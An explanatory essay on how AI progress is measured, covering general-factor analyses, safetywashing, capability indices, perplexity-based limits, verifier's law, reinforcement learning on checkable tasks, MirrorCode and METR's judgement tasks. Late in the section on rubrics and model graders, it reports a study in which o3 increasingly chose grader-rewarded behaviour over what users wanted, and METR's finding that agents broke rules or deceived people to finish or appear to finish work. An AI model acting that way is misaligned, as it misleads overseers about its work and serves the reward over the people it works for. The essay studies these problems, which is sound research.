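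Ruan and colleagues found different smaller components. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly programming. The first three components together explained about 97% of the variance. Studies also differ on the number of factors. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another from that year that found only a general factor. Such differences are hardly surprising, because a set of tests can reveal only the differences it can detect.

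### Safety scores that follow capability

Ren and colleagues tested whether AI safety benchmarks measure anything beyond this general factor. They gave each chat model a capability score, based on the first principal component of results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, and checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking by capability.

Developers often use two of the benchmarks to measure alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. On Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. On MT-Bench, a language model grades conversations in a way meant to match human preferences. The correlation with capability was 62.1% for Chatbot Arena and 78.7% for MT-Bench. A thirteenth capability test that correlated 67.5% with each of the other twelve would correlate about 81% with their combined score, so MT-Bench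 behaves almost like another capability test.

Many of the other safety benchmarks in the paper also correlated highly with capability. The paper defines "safetywashing" as presenting a general improvement in capability as progress on safety. For example, a company could train a larger model, do no additional safety work, and report a better safety score.

The results for Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench are not very surprising, since people usually prefer a competent answer. The improvement can still be real when the correlation is high, because a model that understands instructions better may well cause fewer accidents. But the score can't show that the developer did anything for safety beyond making the model more capable, and a more capable model may also do more harm if someone misuses it. Ren and colleagues recommend that builders of safety benchmarks publish the correlation with capability,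 but they add that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

### Fitness, practice or the choice of events

Suppose a decathlete improves in all ten events over a season. She may have become fitter, which helps with everything, or she may have practised each event separately. She may also have become worse at swimming, which the decathlon doesn't test.

Burnham calls the first two possibilities for AI a "deep" world and a "contingent" one. In the deep world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves the model at all of them. In the contingent world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do it all because customers want models that can do many things.

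One general ability and several unrelated abilities that improve together can produce identical data. For example, a company might have separate teams for mathematics, coding and law, each of which raises its own score from 20% to 30%, 40% and 50% in successive models without helping the others. The three scores would correlate perfectly, and a single component would explain all the variance, even though the three abilities are unrelated.

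AI's history includes both narrow and general systems. AlphaGo played Go better than any person and could do nothing else. Language models learned to predict text from the web and then beat specialised programs at many language tasks that nobody had trained them for.

Claudiness is some evidence for the contingent world, as Burnham says, because Anthropic's work on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. But by June 2026, Claude Fable 5 was well ahead of GPT-5.5 on FrontierMath's hardest problems. Anthropic may have worked on mathematics separately, or general improvement may have been enough, and we can't tell which from the scores.

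*Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) gives more direct evidence that preparation matters. Models scored higher on a benchmark when word frequencies in their training data were closer to those in the benchmark. Choosing training documents to match those frequencies more closely also raised scores. These results fit the equal-practice experiment of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, in which the newer models' lead disappeared.

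The way people choose the benchmarks and models leaves gaps like the missing swimming event. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. Developers are likely to be working on anything that is both valuable and widely used. A test on which every model scores zero would get a high difficulty in the fit but would hardly change any model's estimated capability. A model also needs at least four scores to be included, and Ho and colleagues left out agents built for a single benchmark. The data are therefore unlikely to include a program like AlphaGo, which would weaken the correlations.

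### Asking the decathlete to swim

The best test would be a private benchmark in an unusual subject, whose builders didn't choose questions because current models got them wrong. If models with higher index values also scored higher on it, even among models of similar age and training computation, that would be good evidence for a shared ability. If their scores seemed unrelated to their index values, the contingent explanation would be much more likely.

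Burnham suggests a test of this kind but sees two difficulties. Outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't be sure which subjects are unusual for it. He also suspects that benchmarks get more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would make general ability look weaker than it is. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 were fairly close to such a test, but their makers had looked for tasks that models failed, and companies had months to practise on similar games.

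A training experiment would avoid some of these problems. A developer could train one of two copies of a model with reinforcement learning in mathematics only, then compare the copies on law, biology and programming. If the trained copy also improved in all of these subjects, that would be evidence for the deep world, whereas improvement in mathematics alone would be evidence for the contingent one. Burnham notes that developers are spending heavily on training tasks for particular industries, which suggests that they don't expect general improvement to be enough. But they might still buy such tasks if practice in one industry also helped in others.

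Ho and colleagues tried a rougher test with existing scores. They compared 9 benchmarks for which large developers had published scores with 10 for which they had not, all from 2024 or later. If developers had mainly practised for the benchmarks they report, models should look more capable on those. The models did look more capable, but only by 0.12 units, or between two and three months of progress at the average rate, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

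That is evidence that most of the progress did not come from preparing for a few famous tests. But the comparison can't detect preparation that helped every model equally, because it would only lower the benchmark's estimated difficulty. Many of the unreported benchmarks also resemble the reported ones, so preparing for the reported ones could also help on the others.

The correlations and these partial tests best fit a mixture of skills that carry over between tasks and skills that don't. Some skills clearly carry over, since general-purpose models have solved mathematics problems and hidden games that nobody could have prepared them for in detail. But large differences between subjects have persisted for years. In February 2026, the best models won or tied most comparisons on GDPval but completed 4% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

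Burnham doesn't expect progress to stop even if the world is mostly contingent. Developers could keep raising all the scores as long as they had the money, data and computing power to work on everything at once, but each improvement would need its own share of these resources.

### Points without a natural unit

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, the first of which appeared in September 2024. Since then, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Whether these comparisons are meaningful depends on which transformations of the scale are allowed.

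Moving the scale's zero point or changing the size of its unit doesn't affect comparisons between growth rates. If a day warms twice as fast in the afternoon as in the morning, it does so in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. But stretching the top of the scale more than the bottom would change these comparisons, even though every model would keep its rank and, with a matching change to the S-curve, every predicted score would stay the same.

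METR's time horizon is a scale of this kind. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. Steady gains on the index might therefore correspond to exponential growth in the horizon. If a series of models gains 10 points a year, its horizon might grow from 1 hour to 4, 16 and then 64 hours over three years.

Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. In the model, both rises multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. This convention is reasonable, but the data don't require it, because the straight-line version of the formula fitted about as well. In that version, equal rises add the same number of percentage points to the benchmark score.

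People's impressions are also inconclusive. In an analysis that included older data, Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of about 0.6 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 1 unit from GPT-4 to GPT-5, yet many people had been more impressed by the earlier jump. The researchers suggest that the later gain felt smaller because many models were released between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that their estimates for the oldest models are unreliable.

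A sudden doubling of growth would remain a doubling under any smooth change of scale, because the change would multiply growth just before and just after the jump by the same factor, but a gradual speed-up could disappear under such a change. Ho and colleagues estimated growth of 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards, but each figure is an average over more than a year, so a gradual speed-up could look much the same as a sudden one. Their method also detected acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulations that had none.

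METR's chart also shows a speed-up in 2024, which makes it more likely that the change is real. Its size is less certain, because the speed-up was 40% on METR's chart and 90% on the index.

### When the parts of an index change

Artificial Analysis takes a simpler approach with its Intelligence Index, choosing the tests and their weights itself and replacing tests that are no longer useful. Version 5, from October 2026, gives a quarter of the weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. FrontierCode 2.0 counts for 15%, for example, and HLE-Diamond for 10%. For the first time, most of the weight (60%) goes to tests with private questions or withheld answers.

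A model's score can change a good deal when the tests change, even if the model doesn't. In version 4.3, the best open-weights model (one whose parameters anyone can download) was 3 points behind the leader. In version 5, the gap was 12 points counting Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters were not yet available, and 26 points counting only models that people could already download.

Keeping questions secret explains at most part of the gap between the open models and the leading companies' models on the new tests. Epoch AI does see some evidence that the open models' developers optimise for benchmarks more aggressively, which could have inflated their scores on public tests. But HLE-Diamond's questions are public, and it showed one of the widest gaps, with Claude Opus 5.5 scoring 68% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 37%. The new tests may be harder in ways that favour the leading companies' models.

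Version 5 also shows that the overall ranking of models of similar strength can differ from their ranking on individual tests. Opus 5.5 had the highest total, 58, but it led only three of the nine tests, and five other models led the remaining six. Kimi K3.1 Pro, 12 points behind overall, came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work in a computer terminal. A general factor can explain most of the difference between a model from 2023 and one from 2026 and still be a poor guide to which of this month's models is best at a particular job.

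The score also depends on the effort setting. Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost ten times as much per task. An index whose parts keep changing is hard to use for tracking progress over several years, so Artificial Analysis has launched a separate Progress Index for that purpose.

### Perplexity, a yardstick without a task list

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring progress without any benchmark tasks. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommends perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it hasn't seen before and gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss and the perplexity are then:

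loss = average of −ln(probability given to the token that actually came next)

perplexity = exp(loss)

If a model always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter, its loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity. Testers measure it on the base model, before reinforcement learning.

The measure doesn't require anyone to pick tasks or write an answer key, and it doesn't saturate the way an exam does. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) observes that it has held up well while many benchmarks became obsolete. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to promise not to cross a limit until they have become better, by some concrete standard, at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

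Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He publishes Anthropic's own loss curve and calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the main stage of training on text. But he objects to basing a limit on loss, because loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, and because a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic also objects that developers held back by a limit could use the time to find better ways of training models.

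His figures for OpenAI's models support the first objection. The Chinese technology column 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, lists them with the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. OpenAI's own chart provides similar evidence, since loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from reasoning. OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens during those years, which may distort the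 comparison. Pretraining has improved again since GPT-5.3.

In the table, the index rose by 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 while skill at predicting text stayed the same, so at least two things contribute to a high score. Reinforcement learning may have made the models better at reasoning in general, or mainly at the kinds of task they practised. *Epoch AI*, an online profile of the organisation, explains that Anthropic's version of the index uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and that its values aren't comparable with Epoch AI's public ones. Outsiders therefore can't check which kinds of task Anthropic's version favours.

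Perplexity also has a problem with units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared. A developer could also make a model look worse than it is. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity is infinite because it gives some tokens a probability of zero.

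Ivanov also estimated how much a perplexity limit would slow progress. He measured perplexity for the base versions of 19 open-weights reasoning models and compared it with the models' values on Epoch AI's index. Among models with equal perplexity, the index still rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% of the best open models' yearly gain of 13.3 points. If the leading closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov doesn't assume, a perplexity limit could at most halve the pace of progress.

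The actual slowdown could be smaller because, as Kaplan warns, developers who couldn't improve pretraining would put more money into reinforcement learning. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) report in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki himself listed progress outside pretraining among the difficulties with his proposal. They still think a limit would do some good, preferably as part of a broader set of rules.

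## Tasks without a clear right answer: does being measurable speed progress?

Much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning, which works only if a developer has some way to score the model's attempts. Measurement may therefore help cause fast progress. If abilities that a program can score improve faster than others, benchmarks will overstate general progress even when no model has seen the questions and the answer key is correct.

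### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), starts from the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but is quick to check. For other tasks, the difference is small. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Some ideas are much harder to check than to propose. Inventing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment, but testing whether it is healthy would take years.

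People can make work easier to check by preparing tools in advance, such as an answer key for a competition problem or a thorough set of unit tests for a program.

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both possible and easy to verify. He gives five conditions:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
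- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
- The result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions from worse to better.

A school arithmetic problem easily meets the first four conditions, while advice to a friend about changing careers meets none of them. Most benchmarks fail the fifth because each answer is either right or wrong, but Wei points out that averaging over many questions gives a graded score.

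Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved them so far. The surveys of saturation don't support such a sweeping claim, since about half of the benchmarks in the survey of 60 still separated the best models. Wei also says that a benchmark that fails the first four conditions would struggle to become popular, so the well-known ones include hardly any tasks that are difficult to check. Without more of those tasks for comparison, the solved benchmarks can't show that being easy to check speeds progress.

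ARC-AGI-1 is a partial counterexample. A computer could check answers to its coloured-grid puzzles instantly, yet they took five years to solve. Wei could fairly reply that reinforcement learning didn't work well on language models for most of that time, and in his essay he describes it as something that "finally works". If so, a verifier speeds up progress only when developers also have a training method that can use it.

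### Attempt, check, reward, adjust

Suppose a developer wants a model to write better code. One of the training tasks is to write a function that counts the working days between two dates, and the developer has 20 unit tests for it. In one common method, training goes like this:

1. The model makes eight attempts, which differ because its answers are partly random.
2. A program runs the tests on each attempt. Two attempts pass all 20 tests and six don't.
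3. Each passing attempt gets a reward of 1 and each failing one gets 0. The average is 0.25, and the program subtracts it from each reward, which leaves +0.75 for a pass and −0.25 for a failure.
4. The program adjusts the model's parameters slightly, so that the choices in the passing attempts become more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely.

The developer repeats this with thousands of other tasks. Nobody has to show the model a good solution or explain what went wrong. If the model passed because it tested its function with a public holiday in the input before submitting it, it becomes a little more likely to test its work next time.

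When all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. How often this happens depends on how hard the task is for the model:

| Model's success rate on the task | Chance that eight attempts include both a pass and a failure |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 8% |

Practice is therefore most useful on tasks that the model sometimes gets right. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts gains almost nothing from practice, while one that succeeds once in ten can learn a lot. This could be another reason scores stay near zero for a long time and then climb quickly. Partial credit helps with very hard tasks, because a program that passes 12 of 20 tests can score higher than one that passes three.

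Checks need to be fast because practice requires so many of them. Ten rounds of practice on 10,000 tasks, with eight attempts at each task, require 800,000 checks. At one second per check, 100 computers sharing the work would finish in a little over two hours. If each check took an expert an hour, as it did for GDPval's graders, the same work would take 400 working years.

### Rebuilding a program

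A benchmark with a verifier contains everything this kind of training needs. Even if the test questions are private, a developer can make new ones the same way the benchmark's builders did, for example by applying SWE-bench's method to GitHub repositories other than the 12 it used.

In MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI and METR released in 2026, an agent must rebuild one of 25 existing programs without internet access or the original source code. The agent can run the original program and read its documentation. If the program prints calendars, for instance, the agent can request any month and compare the output with its own version's.

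The grader then runs the new program on hundreds or thousands of test cases, about a third of which the agent has never seen. According to Epoch AI, every output must match the original's exactly. The original program supplies the right answers, so nobody has to write an answer key. A developer could turn other open-source programs into practice tasks this way. Epoch AI has published its scaffold and 22 of the 25 programs.

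Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a 16,000-line biology toolkit, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, so the agent was between 6 and 49 times as fast, assuming a 40-hour week. The best AI versions of gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests. Strictly, they still failed, but the remaining test covers an obscure command for editing dates, and few users would notice the error.

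The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 had the top score, 56%, when the benchmark was released, and that every model failed the most complex tasks. AI could therefore do just over half of the benchmark before outsiders could use it. Clark (2026) quotes the benchmark's makers as saying that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could manage only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

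Memorisation probably explains only a small part of this. The programs are open source, so the models had probably seen the code in training. But agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild some they had memorised.

A test with a small budget may miss abilities that the model already has. One MirrorCode attempt ran for 19 days and cost $2,600, whereas many coding benchmarks allow only $1 to $10 per attempt.

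MirrorCode fits verifier's law, but a similar benchmark fits it much less well. In Mercor's *ProgramBench*, agents rebuild 100 programs, each from the working original and its documentation. The programs range from small command-line tools to the video processor FFmpeg and the database SQLite. The top score listed is 4.3%. A computer can check these tasks in much the same way as MirrorCode's, so the lower score must have other causes, such as larger programs, tighter limits or older models. A task can still be very hard even when a verifier lets developers train on it.

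### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

METR studied the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, looking for weaknesses in work that is harder to check. It combined benchmark results with eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to work out how to mimic sunlight. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that when progress is easy to verify, agents can finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, such as rebuilding programs, finding security flaws and making code faster. The agents were much weaker when they needed strategic judgement or had to predict what an opponent would do.

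In a June 2026 evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 did well on METR's hardest software tasks, including some that no public model had solved before. But on an open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. A benchmark with a verifier can't reveal this weakness, because its builders have already decided what counts as success.

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues at METR expanded their tests of AI research skills to include tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Designing evaluations is a normal part of the researchers' own work, and it has no answer key. A good design has to measure something that matters, be practical to run and give a result that people can interpret.

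Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if a design can clear the bar without being good enough for a researcher to want to use it. The rating is at least as informative as the count of useful designs, which stays at zero until models become quite good, even if their designs are improving.

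In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September had already included a similar test, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, which is based on a dataset of rated arguments. Such ratings can serve as an answer key, which makes the task easy to score. But the model then gets credit for agreeing with the raters, which amounts to good judgement only if the raters judge well.

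The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. But two tasks can't represent judgement in general, since a model might be poor at designing evaluations and still be good at choosing which of three job candidates to hire.

### The pull of cheap tasks

Benchmark builders have the same reasons as developers to prefer work that a computer can check. People need about 132 hours to judge one new system on the Remote Labor Index, and experts would need more than 220 hours in total to make a single comparison for each of GDPval's public tasks. A computer can mark GSM8K in minutes, and again whenever a developer changes the model.

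Collecting tasks has a similar effect. SWE-bench took its problems and tests from public records, while FrontierCode's first 150 tasks took maintainers at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. A small university group can manage the first method but not the second.

These costs affect which abilities get a benchmark, and may help explain why clinicians' paperwork had none. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work* estimates that even GDPval leaves out more than half of work activities.

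AI isn't necessarily bad at tasks without a clear right answer. Models might do very well on a benchmark of eulogies, for example, even though it would be expensive to grade.

The choice of tasks also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify. Easy checking is only one of several possible causes of the faster progress. Developers had deliberately worked on both fields, and they had other reasons to work on programming, because programmers pay for coding agents and the web is full of code to learn from.

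A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, helps separate these causes. Models write machine-learning code for unusual problems without outside tools, and a program scores the results. Epoch AI found no acceleration on this benchmark and suggests that recent reinforcement learning hadn't focused on this kind of set-up. The benchmark had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real speed-up. Still, the result suggests that scores rise faster when developers train for a kind of task, and that automatic scoring alone isn't enough to speed up progress.

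### Rubrics and model graders

Developers can also score a vague task by using a rubric, which is a list of specific requirements with points for each. A rubric for a condolence letter might give points for naming the person who died, including a particular memory, offering practical help and staying under 200 words. A language model can check all four in seconds, but a tactless letter could still meet every requirement.

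Developers can also have people rate a sample of answers and train a second model to imitate their ratings. That model can then grade as many answers as the developer wants. Like the rubric, it meets Wei's conditions of speed and scale, so the main question is whether its grades match the quality of the work.

The maintainers' lists of blockers in FrontierCode are good evidence that detailed requirements can capture more than unit tests do. The method depends on experts knowing in advance what they will object to, which is realistic for a patch to their own project but would be much harder for a new research direction.

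The automated judge for the Remote Labor Index passed almost three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as people did, so people had rejected at least 65% of the projects it passed. A developer who used this judge as the source of rewards would mostly be rewarding unacceptable work. The model could easily learn to make its pictures more attractive without fixing errors such as misshapen bathrooms.

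METR's philosophical task is also evidence about how well models can grade, because it requires them to score arguments. If they do this worse than people, their scores will be less useful than human scores for training other models. More human ratings could improve model graders, but these graders were supposed to replace expensive human judgement.

A model trained with a consistent grader can still learn the wrong behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one behavior and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it chose. Versions from later in the run more often chose the behavior they believed the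 grader would reward.

Satisfying an accurate verifier is nearly the same as doing the task well. But when a rubric leaves out something important or a judge is easy to impress, a model that has learned to please graders will do what earns the reward rather than what the task requires. The experiment used an older model without the safety training that released models receive, so it doesn't show how common the problem is in current products. But METR also found that agents facing hard tasks often broke rules or deceived people to finish the work or appear to finish it.

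### Skill that carries over

Practice on checkable tasks might also improve work that nobody scores. A model that learns to plan, test its assumptions and notice mistakes while programming could do the same when writing a strategy paper. If enough of this skill transfers, developers don't need a verifier for every ability.

Some evidence suggests that models also improve on tasks without a clear right answer. Models became better at designing evaluations within a year, according to METR's ratings. When maintainers reviewed patches by Claude Opus 4 and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main improvement was in code quality, which the hidden tests don't measure. The best score on GDPval, which human experts grade, also rose quickly.

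But none of these results shows that the skill came from practice with verifiers. Anthropic may have trained its models directly on ratings of code quality, and developers can pay professionals to grade office documents. Developers rarely publish enough about their training to rule this out.

Other evidence suggests that transfer is incomplete. METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 found a substantial improvement over Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". METR based this finding mainly on a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and on information from Anthropic. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. But a model could gain a lot of judgement from its practice and still fall well short of full automation, which is a very high standard.

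The experiment with two copies of a model, which would help distinguish general skill from separate practice, could also test for transfer here. A developer could train one copy only on tasks with a verifier, then have METR's staff rate evaluation designs from both copies without knowing which copy produced each. If the trained copy's designs were clearly better, that would be direct evidence of transfer. Until someone publishes such a test, partial transfer seems the best explanation of why models' judgement has improved but remains weaker than their programming.

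### Is the unmeasured part really slow?

People often say that AI progresses quickly where success is easy to measure and slowly elsewhere. The claim about slow progress is hard to test, because showing that an ability improves slowly requires measuring it at least twice, and a good measure would also give developers something to train on.

Models do worse on METR's judgement tasks than in programming, but these results don't show that their judgement is improving more slowly. METR's time horizon grows about tenfold in a year. During roughly the same year, models' evaluation designs went from clearly below the bar to borderline above it. We can't compare the two gains because they have no common scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the same problem for measures of general AI ability. For some abilities, such as making scientific breakthroughs,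 even a low success rate would change the world.

Unreliable grading can also make steady progress look slow. Suppose a new model's work is truly better than an older model's in 70% of comparisons. Graders who recognise the better work 90% of the time will prefer the new model in 66% of comparisons. If they recognise it only 60% of the time, as they might with research ideas, they will prefer the new model in just 54%. The improvement is the same in both cases, but it would take about 40 comparisons to distinguish it from chance in the first case and more than 600 in the second.

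Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Some kinds of evidence are still available:

- Experts can compare old and new models' work side by side without knowing which is which. This prevents their standards from drifting between one year and the next, but it requires many hours of their time.
- Companies can record which tasks employees delegate to AI, how often they accept the result and how much they have to redo. The mix of tasks changes as models improve, as it did in OpenAI's data.
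- Independent assessors can interview staff and examine unreleased models, as METR did at Anthropic. Outsiders then have to trust conclusions whose supporting evidence may be confidential.
- Researchers can wait for the results of a decision. If an AI system recommends ten research projects and people pursue them, the successes and failures will eventually be a fair test of its judgement. By then, the system that made the recommendations may be several years out of date.
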